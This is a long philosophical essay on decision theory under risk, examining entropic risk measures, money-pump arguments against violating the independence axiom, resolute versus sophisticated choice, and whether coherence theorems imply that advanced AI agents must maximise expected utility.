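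Some theorists therefore replace both conditions with convexity, which requires the risk of a portfolio split between two assets to be at most the average of their risks, weighted by their shares. *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing* (Cominetti and Torrico, 2013) discusses entropic risk measures, which are convex but not coherent. The entropic risk of a gamble is the certain loss that an expected-utility maximiser with constant absolute risk aversion would consider just as bad. With the utility function 1 − e^(−0.01w) that Thornley and MacAskill propose for AI systems, one bond has a risk of about $6.65 and a portfolio of half of each bond has a risk of about $5.12, so the agent favours diversification. But two units of the same bond have a risk of about $22.76, more than three times the risk of one unit.

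Entropic measures also avoid a kind of preference reversal that value at risk and expected shortfall allow. In Cominetti and Torrico's example, travel times are independent and normally distributed, and a driver scores each route by its mean time plus one standard deviation. One route to a junction takes 11 minutes on average with a variance of 1, and another takes 10 minutes with a variance of 5. The driver prefers the first, which scores 12 against 12.2. If the driver must then continue along a road that takes 10 minutes on average with a variance of 2, the scores become 22.7 and 22.6, so the driver prefers the second route. For normally distributed times, value at risk and expected shortfall also equal the mean plus some multiple of the standard deviation, so they can produce the same reversal.

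It seems odd that a driver's choice of route should depend on an unavoidable last stretch of road whose delays don't depend on that choice. Cominetti and Torrico prove that entropic measures are the only rank-dependent rules that prevent this. A driver who cares about the spread of the total journey time can reply that the last stretch already makes the arrival time uncertain, so the second route's extra variance adds less to the total standard deviation.

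Cominetti and Torrico also show that, among measures based on expected utility, only entropic ones satisfy translation invariance. Of these, only the limiting case with no risk aversion satisfies homogeneity. An expected-utility maximiser can therefore meet all four of finance's conditions only by maximising mean money and ignoring spread.

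## Can an agent that violates independence be exploited?

Many rules that violate independence still rank lotteries consistently and respect stochastic dominance, so their critics look for series of choices in which the rules lead to bad outcomes. The model for these arguments is the money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* retells an example from 1955 in which a job candidate prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant professorship to the full professorship. A corrupt dean charges $20 for each swap to a contract the candidate likes better. After three swaps, the candidate has the original contract and $60 less.

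Gustafsson thinks a money pump is convincing only if the agent knows all the offers in advance, since anyone can lose money to a trader who knows more than they do. This requirement makes pumps harder to build. A candidate who knows what the dean will offer can take the first swap and refuse the second, because accepting the second would lead to the third. An argument against agents who violate independence therefore has to work even if they can foresee their own choices.

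### Raiffa's coin toss

*The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) generalises a 1968 argument by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. The argument applies to people with the Allais preferences. They prefer L4, a certain $1 million, to L3, which might pay nothing, but they prefer L1, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, to L2, an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Presumably they would pay a dollar to get the lottery they prefer in each pair.

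Suppose a fair coin toss determines which choice the agent faces. On heads they can have L3 for free or L4 for a dollar, and on tails they can have L2 for free or L1 for a dollar. They pay the dollar whichever way the coin lands.

| Plan | Chance of $0 | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L3 on heads, L2 on tails | 45% | 50% | 5% | $0 |
| L4 on heads, L1 on tails | 45% | 50% | 5% | $1 |

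The two plans give the same chances of each prize, so, judged before the toss, paying the dollar gains nothing. Anyone who prefers a lottery to the same lottery with a dollar less in every outcome will agree that the free plan is better. Buchak and other defenders of the Allais preferences accept this.

This is not quite a money pump, because if the coin lands heads and L3 would have paid nothing, the agent who bought L4 is a million dollars better off. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* turns it into one by adding an offer before the toss. The agent starts with L3 on heads and L2 on tails. It knows that after the toss a trader will offer L4 or L1 in exchange for $2, and that it will accept. The trader now offers to cancel this trade for $1. Refusing would lead to the same chances of each prize at a cost of $2, so the agent pays the dollar. It ends up with the lotteries it started with,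 which it could have kept for free by declining every offer.

### Hammond's theorem

The economist Peter Hammond proved a more general result in 1988. According to *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, his theorem combines dynamic consistency, or sticking to one's original plan, with separability, the condition that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Hammond called separability "consequentialism".

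Suppose an agent prefers A to B and is about to see a coin tossed. If the coin lands heads, the agent will choose between A and B, and if it lands tails, the agent will get C. Separability requires the agent to choose on heads as if tails had never been possible, so it takes A. Dynamic consistency requires this choice to match the plan it ranked best before the toss. It must therefore have preferred the mixture of A and C to the mixture of B and C, as independence requires. If its ranking is also complete, transitive and continuous, it maximises expected utility.

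The theorem, which does not involve losses, implies that an agent who violates independence must sometimes either abandon its plans or let its choices depend on things that can no longer happen. *On The Independence Axiom* recommends the second option, in which the agent sticks to its original plan even if it would otherwise choose differently now.

### A pump for the investor with a limit

Gustafsson's Independence Money Pump works against any agent who prefers A to B but prefers a mixture of B and C to the same mixture of A and C. People with the Allais preferences violate independence in this way if they have any preference between a certain $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The investor who maximises mean wealth but accepts at most a 5 per cent chance of ending the year in debt also violates it in this way.

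We can give this investor's three options definite payoffs. B pays $90,000 for certain. A pays $105,000 with probability 0.96 and otherwise loses $20,000. C pays $110,000 with probability 0.92 and otherwise loses $15,000. A and C both have a mean of $100,000, with a 4 and an 8 per cent chance of debt. The investor knows that events will run as follows:

1. The investor holds a ticket that gives it B if a fair coin lands heads and C if it lands tails.
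2. Before the toss, a trader offers to fix the terms of the ticket for $1,000. If the investor pays, it gets B or C, less the $1,000, and has no more choices to make.
3. If the investor declines and the coin lands heads, the trader offers to swap B for A at no charge. On tails the investor keeps C.

| Plan | Chance of debt | Mean wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Pay at the start | 4% | $94,000 |
| Decline, then keep B on heads | 4% | $95,000 |
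| Decline, then swap to A on heads | 6% | $100,000 |

An investor who chooses with foresight works backwards. If the coin lands heads, it would choose between A and B, both within its limit, and take A for the higher mean. Declining the first offer therefore leads to a 6 per cent chance of debt, which is too high, so the investor pays $1,000. It could have kept the same ticket for free by declining both offers, so paying leaves it $1,000 poorer whichever way the coin lands.

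The trader could charge much more. The investor would accept any loss of mean wealth to stay within its limit, so it would pay any fee that keeps the chance of debt at or below 5 per cent. The highest such fee is $90,000, which would leave it with a mean wealth of only $5,000. The same pump works against an investor with the gradual (p/5)¹⁰ penalty described earlier, but the trader can get no more than about $1,080.

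An investor that charges a fixed price for each percentage point of risk never pays. If the price is below $2,500, it prefers A to B and is willing to take the 6 per cent risk, so it declines the first offer and accepts the swap. If the price is higher, it declines both.

### The investor without foresight

A naive investor looks at the same three plans and prefers the second. It declines the first offer, intending to keep B. When the coin lands heads, however, it compares A with B and swaps B for A. It has lost no money, but it has followed a plan with a 6 per cent chance of debt, which its own rule forbids.

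To take money from this investor, the trader needs a different series of offers. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky 2017) describes one that uses a switch and a pair of Allais-like choices. In a version adapted to our investor, the investor starts with a ticket that gives it A if a coin lands heads and C if it lands tails. Before the toss, the investor pays $1,000 to replace A with B, which cuts its chance of debt from 6 to 4 per cent. If the coin lands heads, it pays another $1,000 to change B back to A, so it has spent $2,000 to get what the original ticket would have given it. If the coin lands tails, it gets C, as it would have without the swap, and has spent $1,000.

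An investor with foresight would leave the switch alone, because it would know it would later switch back. So each investor is safe from the pump that works on the other. *On The Independence Axiom* at first described agents with foresight as immune to money pumps, because they never adopt a plan they will later abandon. Elliott Thornley pointed out in the comments that such agents can still pay for something they could have kept for free, and the post's author accepted the correction.

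### What the argument assumes

To get from the investor's $1,000 to the conclusion that its preferences are irrational, Gustafsson needs five assumptions:

- The investor predicts its later choices and takes them into account, a method known as backward induction.
- Separability holds.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- If an agent prefers one option to another, there is some small price at which it would still prefer it.
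- If certain preferences would force an agent to be irrational in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

Backward induction is controversial when it requires agents to trust their own judgement at points they can reach only by making a mistake. That problem does not arise here. If declining the first offer is not a mistake, the investor can trust itself to choose rationally on heads, and it will swap to A. Declining then leads to a 6 per cent chance of debt, so it is a mistake after all.

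The philosopher Arif Ahmed has proposed that agents should, if they can, avoid any option that may lead to a result they would not have chosen from the full set of plans. This policy does not help the investor. From the full set, it would choose to decline both offers, but it will not get that result whether it pays or declines and then swaps. Both options fail Ahmed's test, so the investor has no reason under his policy to prefer either.

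Separability is the most important assumption and the easiest to doubt. If the coin lands heads, the investor applies its 5 per cent limit only to the remaining risk, ignoring the 4 percentage points that came from tails. If it cared about the chance of debt as it stood before the toss, it would see that swapping to A raises that chance from 4 to 6 per cent. It would then keep B, and the pump would fail. Gustafsson objects that an agent who prefers A, all things considered, acts against its own preferences if it keeps B. But the investor's original preference for A applied to choices with no other risk in the background. The pump clearly works against an investor who applies its limit afresh at every choice, but it works against one who keeps count of past risks only if we can show that keeping count is unreasonable.

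Critics of the third assumption, including Buchak, say the investor could not have kept its ticket for free, because before the toss it has no way to make itself refuse the swap, so paying $1,000 may be the best it can do. Gustafsson agrees that the payment is rational given the investor's preferences, but he is criticising those preferences, which are the only reason the investor cannot rely on itself to refuse.

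In 2020, Johanna Thoma raised a deeper problem for arguments that combine backward induction with the principle that agents should follow whichever plan they would pick if they could choose among all plans at the start. Backward induction makes sense if an agent aims at each moment to get what it prefers at that moment. The other principle makes sense if the agent aims to satisfy its initial preferences. Thoma argues that neither aim supports both parts of the argument. Gustafsson replies that we can hold agents to both standards, because the two never conflict for anyone who maximises expected utility. This shows that the standards are compatible, but not that a rational agent must accept both. An investor who aims only to get what she prefers at each moment has no reason to regard the $1,000 as wasted, and one who aims only to satisfy her initial preferences will not swap.

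Expected-utility maximisers might fail the same test. Suppose a trader makes an endless series of offers, each of which adds a dollar to the agent's winnings, but an agent who accepts them all must return everything and pay a fee. Wherever the agent stops, it would have done better by stopping later. Gustafsson concludes that missing a sure gain is not always a sign of irrationality. He therefore counts only cases where the agent gives money to an exploiter for nothing. An expected-utility maximiser with foresight can avoid doing that in this example.

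The assumption about small payments holds in the investor's case, but a hard limit can violate it. Suppose one lottery pays exactly $0 with probability 0.1 and $100,000 otherwise, and another pays a certain $50,000. The investor prefers the first, which has a higher mean and cannot leave it in debt. But it will not pay even a cent for that lottery, because doing so would create a 10 per cent chance of debt. For agents who cannot make small payments, Gustafsson assumes instead that they will accept a chance of having to pay, rather than a certain payment. The investor would accept a fee that it must pay with probability 0.4, because this would create only a 4 per cent chance of debt.

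Gustafsson defends generalising from one possible case to all cases on the grounds that there is no rational luck. Whether someone is rational should not depend on whether they happen to meet a clever trader. That is plausible as a claim about consistent preferences, but it matters less to a fund that wants to know whether its rule will lose it money. If no one who deals with the fund can arrange the series of choices a money pump requires, the fund has no practical reason to change its rule because of the money pump.

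### Why the full axiom needs more

The money pump shows, at most, that an agent who prefers A to B must not prefer the mixture of B and C to the mixture of A and C. Expected utility theory needs the stronger axiom that such an agent must prefer the mixture of A and C. An agent who is indifferent between the mixtures, or cannot compare them, meets the first requirement but not the second.

For example, an agent that considers only the worst possible outcome prefers a certain $1 to a certain $0. But if a coin toss pays $0 on tails, the agent is indifferent between getting $1 and $0 on heads, because the worst outcome is $0 either way. Mixing each of two options with the same third option can make this agent indifferent between them but never reverses its preference, so the Independence Money Pump does not work against it.

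To rule out indifference, Gustafsson adds transitivity and dominance, the principle that making one part of a lottery worse makes the whole lottery worse. Suppose an agent prefers A to B but is indifferent between their mixtures with C. Let A⁻ be a slightly worse version of A that the agent still prefers to B. The mixture of A⁻ and C is worse than the mixture of A and C by dominance, and therefore worse than the mixture of B and C by transitivity. The agent then prefers A⁻ to B but has the opposite preference between their mixtures with C, so a trader can money-pump the agent. An agent who considers only the worst outcome violates dominance, so the case against that agent depends on the dominance principle, not on a series of trades.

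This method does not help if the agent cannot compare the mixtures, so Gustafsson also has to assume completeness and defend it with a separate money pump.

### Is there a coherence theorem?

Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, draws a broader conclusion from examples like the switch. He claims that if we cannot describe an agent as maximising expected utility, it must be using a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy would leave it better off in some way and worse off in none. He says that his examples are not proofs, and that the real argument is the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. Writers on AI safety have used the claim to predict that sufficiently advanced AI systems will behave like expected-utility maximisers.

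In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley, writing as EJT, argues that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage theorems identify which preferences amount to maximising expected utility, but they are not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments describe sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Wald's theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Money pump arguments remain, but they rest on substantive assumptions that may be false.

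Thornley's main target is completeness. Suppose an agent cannot rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, and adding or subtracting a dollar would not change that. It might swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but together they cost it a dollar. Thornley suggests that the agent adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It would then keep the album after giving up the egg. The policy never requires it to act against a preference, because it does not prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album. Another money pump, from Gustafsson, forces an agent with incomplete preferences to pay, but it assumes separability, which Thornley's policy violates.

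Some readers objected that the results on Thornley's list are real theorems and clearly concern coherence. He replied that his claim was only that none of them shows that every agent who does not maximise expected utility will pursue a dominated strategy in some situation. He is right about that. Hammond's theorem comes closer than those on the list, but it assumes separability.

Thornley also suggests that if the argument for completeness fails, so do the arguments for the other axioms, but this doesn't follow for independence. Gustafsson needs completeness to establish the full axiom, but his money pump against outright reversals, which include the investor's preferences, uses neither completeness nor transitivity. The investor could avoid the loss by adopting a policy like Thornley's, but it would then have to keep B on heads, when it strictly prefers A if separability holds.

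### Why not decline every offer?

An agent who never trades can't lose money to a trader. In the investor's case, declining both offers also leaves it with the plan it would have chosen at the start. But a general policy of refusing trades would lead it to reject good ones. If it held B and faced no other risk, it would turn down a free swap to A and give up $10,000 of mean wealth, with no offsetting benefit under its own rule. It could instead accept free swaps and refuse only those it must pay for, but if it wouldn't pay even a cent to get an option, it is hard to say that it prefers that option.

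Avoiding suspicious traders would not help either. The investor might face the same choices if a bank charged $1,000 more for an account that stops customers from moving their savings into riskier funds. The bank need not be trying to exploit anyone, and an investor who foresees moving its savings would pay for the restriction.

An experimental study from 2016 found that people do not let others money-pump them repeatedly. Gustafsson does not count this against his argument. If people escape by changing their preferences once they notice the losses, he thinks they have learned what money-pump arguments are meant to show.

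The investor could adopt a narrower policy of accepting the swap to A in ordinary circumstances but refusing it when tails would have led to C. This saves the $1,000 and keeps the chance of debt at 4 per cent. But the investor must then base its choice between A and B on something that did not happen, which violates separability.

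## Can an agent stay consistent by judging whole plans?

The investor with the 5 per cent limit pays $1,000 for nothing because, once the coin lands heads, it applies its limit as if the toss had never happened. It could instead compare complete plans before the toss, choose the best and carry it out. The best plan within its limit is to decline both offers, and if the investor sticks to that plan and keeps B when the coin lands heads, it pays the trader nothing.

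The LessWrong user wedrifid stated the general idea in a discussion of whether an agent can reasonably reject the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Such an agent has preferences between probability distributions over complete histories of the world, not only between the histories themselves. For example, it might maximise its mean utility while limiting the probability of ending up with low utility. Wedrifid called these agents coherent and thought it mattered little whether anyone called them irrational. When another user guessed that continuity was the axiom to reject, wedrifid agreed that this seemed most likely. A fixed limit violates both continuity and independence, but the violation of independence is what lets a trader take the investor's money.

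Wedrifid is right in the least demanding sense of "coherent", but whether the agent is consistent over time depends on which distribution it uses later. Once the coin has landed heads, every history in which it landed tails has probability zero. An investor that updates its probabilities and then applies its limit swaps B for A, while one that still uses its probabilities from before the toss keeps B. Both rank distributions over complete histories, but only the second avoids the pump, and it needs a reason to keep using probabilities it knows are out of date.

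### Risks already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argued that for an agent who violates independence, a risk still matters after it fails to materialise, because the agent has borne it. Similarly, what someone wants for dinner may depend on what they had for lunch. Critics who tell the agent to ignore the branches that did not occur assume that its preferences on one branch do not depend on the others. The agent denied this when it rejected independence, so Machina thinks the critics beg the question.

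Machina's example is a mother who has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a fair coin than give it to either of them outright. Before the toss, Benjamin gets her to confirm that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat. He loses, reminds her what she said, and asks her to toss again. Machina expects her to reply that he has had his chance. Her refusal fits her original preference, because she wanted the chances to be even, and tossing once more if Abigail won the first toss would give Benjamin a 75 per cent chance of the treat.

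The investor can be in the same position, because it prefers a coin toss between B and C to either one. If it ignores past tosses, it will want to toss again whether it gets B or C, so it will never stop. If it counts the risk it has already run, it will stop after one toss. Tossing again after getting B would raise the chance of debt, as seen from the start, from 4 to 6 per cent. Tossing again after getting C would lower that chance to 2 per cent, but also lower mean wealth from $95,000 to $92,500.

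The mother's behaviour is easy to sympathise with, but fairness may explain it. If winning the treat in a fair toss is a different outcome from being handed it, she may be maximising expected utility. An investor who cares only about final wealth cannot give this explanation without changing what they count as an outcome.

### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen reached a similar conclusion in 1990 by a different route. His resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and sticks to it, even if another choice would look better later. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, illustrates this with a 1976 story of Hammond's. Someone would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and then stop. They would rather never take it than become an addict, but they know that once addicted they will prefer to continue. A naive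 agent starts, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. A sophisticated agent foresees this and never starts, while a resolute agent starts and then stops as planned.

Machina's argument does not help the potential addict, because the story contains no unrealised risks. The person comes to want something different, and resolute choice requires them to act against that new desire. Machina's agent does not face this conflict, because once it has taken into account the risks it has borne, it wants to do what it planned.

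On both views, the investor plans before the toss to decline both offers, and if the coin lands heads it keeps B and pays nothing. Machina's investor still counts the 4 percentage points of risk from tails after the coin lands heads. Adding the 2 that A would contribute would exceed its limit, so it prefers B. McClennen's investor may be tempted by A's higher mean, but it keeps B because it resolved to do so.

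The offers that trap a naive investor also fail against one that judges whole plans. This investor pays to replace A with B before the toss, because the change lowers its chance of debt. But it refuses to pay again to change B back to A, so it has paid only for a reduction in risk that it wanted.

### The premise in dispute

*Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework* (Etchart-Vincent, 2002) makes explicit a further assumption behind Hammond's theorem, called reduction. An agent satisfies reduction if it treats a lottery with several stages as the single lottery found by multiplying out the probabilities. If an agent satisfies reduction and separability, and its ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, then it is dynamically consistent in every decision problem if and only if it satisfies independence.

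The investor's preferences are not continuous, but the other conditions imply independence even without continuity. An agent whose preferences reverse when options are mixed must therefore give up reduction, separability or dynamic consistency.

Sophisticated agents keep separability and give up dynamic consistency, because they settle for a plan they did not rank best. Resolute agents give up separability instead. Few theorists have tried giving up reduction. Etchart-Vincent notes that people often violate it, but that an agent without it would struggle to calculate with probabilities in a decision tree.

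Nobody can observe an agent's plan, so Etchart-Vincent proposes comparing what the agent does with what it would do if it had to make all its choices before any uncertainty was resolved. If the investor had to give a broker written instructions before the toss, it would tell the broker to decline both offers. The investor is dynamically consistent if it does the same when it can wait to see how the coin lands.

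The two sides can agree on the probabilities and on the investor's preferences before the toss. They can also agree that it is foolish to pay for something one could have kept for free. They disagree about separability, which requires the investor, after heads, to rank A and B as if tails had never been possible.

Machina is partly right that critics beg the question. They cannot support separability merely by saying that what did not happen cannot matter, because this is also the usual argument for independence. They need a further reason why it cannot matter at the moment of choice. But separability and independence are different conditions, because sophisticated agents accept separability and reject independence.

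Hill (2020) argues, for bets whose probabilities are unknown, that economists have formalised dynamic consistency incorrectly, and that a better version is compatible with preferences that violate expected utility theory. The investor might count as consistent under a better definition, but on heads it must still either keep B or swap, and if it expects to swap, it will still pay the $1,000.

### Acting on a plan one would now reject

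In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson tries to supply the missing reason by asking what resolute agents prefer when they have to act. If the investor still prefers A to B after heads, all things considered, then keeping B is irrational. A defender might answer that following the plan serves the investor's ends, since keeping B is better than paying $1,000 at the start. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason before the toss but no longer is, because the investor is now choosing between B and A, not between B and B less $1,000, and it prefers A.

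Perhaps adopting the plan changes the investor's preferences, so that it now prefers B. The trader then gets nothing, but Gustafsson thinks this supports his argument, because the investor had to abandon its original preferences to escape exploitation. He also points out that changing one's preferences is an extra option, which the original problem did not include. If we add that option, we can also suppose that it costs $1,500, in which case the investor would do better to pay the trader $1,000.

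A third possibility is that adopting the plan makes the investor unable to depart from it. Gustafsson finds this implausible, since someone who has decided to keep a ticket can still hand it over. People can take steps to bind themselves. Etchart-Vincent mentions drinkers who throw away their bottles or tell everyone that they have given up. But these steps are new options too, and they change the decision problem.

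Some defenders of resolute choice suggest that the investor still prefers A but also has a higher-order preference for sticking to its plans. Gustafsson answers that an agent's overall preferences should already include everything it cares about. He also considers a weaker policy, on which the agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. That policy might help an agent who cannot compare its options, like the one with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, but it does not help an investor who strictly prefers A.

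These objections are strong against the potential addict, who does want to continue, but weaker against Machina's investor, who never preferred A in these circumstances. The investor prefers A to B when it faces no other risk, and B to A when tails would have brought C. It has both preferences before and after the toss, so it does not have to suppress either or change its mind.

To criticise this investor, Gustafsson has to say that its preference between A and B should not depend on what would have happened on tails. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he says something similar about missed opportunities: an option the agent could have chosen earlier should not concern it now. He also describes his defence of separability as a separate part of his argument, so the pump alone is not meant to establish it. But an unrealised risk is different from a missed opportunity. The investor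 considers the other branch because it is trying to keep the plan's total chance of debt below 5 per cent, not because it regrets something it gave up, and it cannot stay below that limit if it ignores the other branch whenever it makes a choice.

A critic can still ask why the total should matter after the toss, since nothing the investor does now can affect what would have happened on tails. Choosing A would leave the investor with only a 4 per cent chance of debt, and keeping B gives up $10,000 of mean wealth. The investor can answer only that it cares about the risk of the whole plan. That is consistent, but people who want a limit because they fear bankruptcy may care more about the risk they still face.

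### One agent or a series of selves

Rachael Briggs argues that even agents with foresight can be irrational if they maximise risk-weighted expected utility. In Briggs's example, Rhoda uses the p² rule and must choose between two of the Allais lotteries. She prefers L4, a certain $1 million, to the riskier L3. Someone offers to pay her a small sum and tell her whether the draw will fall among the eleven tickets on which the lotteries differ. If she learned that it would, she would prefer L3. She foresees this and declines the offer, although she could have accepted the payment and still chosen L4. Briggs concludes that Rhoda gave up an available strategy that would have been better however things turned out.

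In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak replies that this strategy was never available. On one view of agency, a person is a series of selves, each with its own preferences, and the present self relates to later ones much as it does to other people. It can offer them incentives or remove some of their options, but it cannot choose for them. This view makes sense of sophisticated choice, but it also implies that an agent's options are only what it can do now.

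We can treat the investor before and after the toss as two people. The first pays $1,000 because the second would otherwise swap B for A. Both would prefer that the first not pay and the second keep B, because the first would then stay within the limit for free and the second would have B without the $1,000 deduction. Game theorists are used to results that are worse for everyone than some alternative, and most do not conclude that any of the players was irrational. Buchak says the same about an agent's successive selves.

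On the other view, a single agent acts over time and can choose a whole strategy. It would then be strange for the agent to treat its later choices as fixed, so resolute choice becomes the natural method. A resolute Rhoda accepts the payment and chooses L4, so she loses nothing either. Buchak therefore thinks critics must hold both that agents have to take their later choices as given and that they are at fault for missing a strategy that depends on changing those choices.

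Buchak does not decide between the two views, but she suggests that resolute choice may be better if a person's successive selves have a unity that separate people lack. She also accepts that anyone who adopts her theory cannot hold both that agents should be sophisticated and that the norms of rationality apply to the agent over time. Her reply does not fully answer Gustafsson's objection to the preferences themselves.

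Other philosophers also disagree about whether rationality applies to single actions or to longer stretches of time. Wlodek Rabinowicz grants in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) that no one can exploit a resolute agent, but he denies that rationality requires agents to be resolute, because he thinks it applies to single actions. Chrisoula Andreou has recently defended the opposite view. As Thoma (2024) explains, Andreou holds that an agent should not end up with a result in a worse category than one she could have had, such as a bad result when she could have had a good one. Thoma agrees with much of Andreou's analysis, but the cases she discusses involve circular preferences, and the investor's preferences are not circular.

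In 1997, David Gauthier recommended sophisticated choice in ordinary cases and resolute choice where sophistication would leave the agent with a needlessly poor result. By that standard, the investor should keep B. But he also thought that a person's past concerns can stop mattering once the person no longer holds them, and a critic could say this about the investor's concern with the risk of tails.

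### Where does the plan begin?

An agent that judges whole plans has to know when its plan began. Suppose two investors have the same wealth and prospects, and each holds ticket B. One inherited the ticket. The other got it because a coin landed heads, and would have got C on tails. If someone offers them A in exchange for B, the first accepts and the second refuses. Machina would accept this difference, since only the second investor has borne the risk of C.

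The rule does not specify whether the limit covers one choice, one year or a lifetime, so it is unclear how far back the investor should look. Suppose it held A last year, avoided debt, and must now choose between A and B again. If both years belong to one plan, choosing A again gives a total chance of debt of 4 per cent plus 4 per cent of the remaining 96, or 7.84 per cent. That exceeds the limit, so the investor must choose B. If a new plan began this year, it can choose A.

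If the investor starts a new plan after every toss, it will swap B for A and the pump will work again. If it has only one plan for its whole life, it must apply a limit to risks it ran before it had thought about them, using probabilities it never assigned. A reasonable compromise is to begin the plan when the investor learns which offers it will receive. This defeats the money pumps that Gustafsson considers convincing, because in those the agent knows about all the offers in advance. But it leaves open what the investor should do when it learns of a new opportunity halfway through.

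Judging plans from the start also has strange results in unlikely branches. Suppose a further lottery, D, pays $1.2 million with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the investor $10,000 in debt. Its mean, $111,000, is higher than A's. The investor has a 1 per cent chance of having to choose between A, B and D, and faces no risk of debt otherwise. Choosing D would add only 0.9 percentage points to the plan's chance of debt, so the best plan within the limit includes D. If the choice arises, the investor must take a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of debt, which it would refuse if it applied its limit afresh.

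### Keeping track of what did not happen

An agent that counts past risks has to remember them, but with a fixed limit this takes very little memory. In the original coin toss, tails used up 4 of the 5 percentage points that the investor allows, which leaves one point for heads. Since heads had a probability of one half, the investor can accept up to a 2 per cent chance of debt after heads, and can forget everything else about tails. An agent with the p² rule has to remember more, because the weight of each outcome depends on the chance of doing better on any branch, including those that did not occur.

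A past risk can affect later choices even if no one remembers it. *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up* gives the example of an economy and credits the idea to the researcher Scott Garrabrant. People who worry about some event spend money preparing for it. If it does not happen, they have less money and influence than they would otherwise have had, so what the economy produces depends on a risk that never materialised. This violates independence, but it is not quite the same as Machina's case, because someone who knew how much money everyone now has could predict what the economy will do without knowing about the earlier risk.

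Briggs's second complaint about risk-weighted expected utility is that the need to consider other branches also makes decisions harder to simplify. In the example, a frozen yoghurt may be cursed and may come with a free topping, which may contain an additive. The possible utilities are −50, −45 and −30 if the yoghurt is cursed, and 10, 15 and 30 if it is not. An expected-utility maximiser can replace any group of these cases with its average and ignore the details. Rhoda cannot, because a case's weight depends on how it ranks against all the others.

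Buchak answers that Rhoda can still consider the cursed cases separately, because every cursed case is worse than every uncursed one. Changing the value of an uncursed yoghurt doesn't change what the cursed cases contribute, as long as the chance of a curse stays the same and every cursed case is still worse. But Rhoda cannot separate yoghurts with a topping from those without one, since a cursed yoghurt without a topping, at −45, ranks between two cursed yoghurts with one. Buchak admits that this makes Rhoda's decisions harder, but thinks it may direct Rhoda's attention to the right question, whether the yoghurt is cursed. An investor with a limit has an easier task, because however the possible cases are grouped, the investor needs to know only each group's probability, mean wealth and chance of debt.

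## Can outcomes be redescribed so that expected utility survives?

The defenders of risk-averse rules discussed so far admit that these rules violate independence and argue that the violation is harmless. Defenders can also deny the violation. The axioms apply to lotteries over outcomes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most contemporary authors define an outcome to include everything about the agent's situation that matters to the agent. A table of money prizes may leave some of this out.

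### "$0 and regret"

Regret could make winning nothing with L3 worse than winning nothing with L1, because someone who chose L3 turned down a certain $1 million, while someone who chose L1 turned down only an 11 per cent chance of it. Suppose the utilities are 0 for $0, 1 for $1 million and 1.2 for $5 million, and regret lowers the utility of winning nothing with L3 by d. Then L1 is worth 0.12 and L2 is worth 0.11, while L3 is worth 1.01 − 0.01d and L4 is worth 1. If d is above 1, the agent has the Allais preferences and still maximises expected utility.

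But the regret has to be severe. In this example it must lower utility by more than $1 million raises it, and by more than nine times as much if $5 million has a utility of 2. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, apply a formula of David Bell's to a similar pair of choices. Most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. Bell's formula adds 1 − e^(−λr) to the money received, where r is how much more the chosen option paid than the other would have. If the lotteries are independent and λ is 0.003, the formula yields both preferences. But the regret of missing out on $4,000 is then equivalent to losing about $163,000, which is hard to believe.

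Redescription is more natural when the extra fact is fairness, as with Machina's mother and her one treat. *Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2015) discusses a similar case, adapted from Peter Diamond, in which a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, with equal claims to it. Many people would rather hold a fair lottery than give the kidney to either patient outright. If the only outcomes are "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it", neither expected utility nor Buchak's rule allows this preference, because neither values a lottery above its best prize. An expected-utility maximiser can prefer the lottery if the outcomes distinguish dying after a fair chance from dying without one, and the first is less bad.

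### Broome's limit

The philosopher John Broome argued in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that any good defence of the Allais preferences will work this way. On his view, if people have a reason to mind winning nothing in L3 more than in L1, the two outcomes differ, and their preferences need not violate independence. If they have no such reason, their preferences are irrational. Buchak denies that these are the only two options, because she thinks someone can reasonably care about how a gamble's outcomes are spread, which is not a feature of any single outcome.

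Broome makes the same point about transitivity. His character Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, which bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering. If "staying at home after turning down mountaineering" counts as a separate outcome, his preferences do not form a circle.

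As the philosopher James Dreier argued in 1996, the axioms rule nothing out if we can always add such details. For example, the rule that scores lotteries by the mean minus twice the standard deviation violates dominance, because it gives a 10 per cent chance of $100 a score of −50. We can still describe an agent who follows this rule as an expected-utility maximiser by assigning a utility of −50 to both "$100 from this gamble" and "$0 from this gamble". The average is −50, whatever the probabilities. The same method works for any agent whose ranking we can express in numbers.

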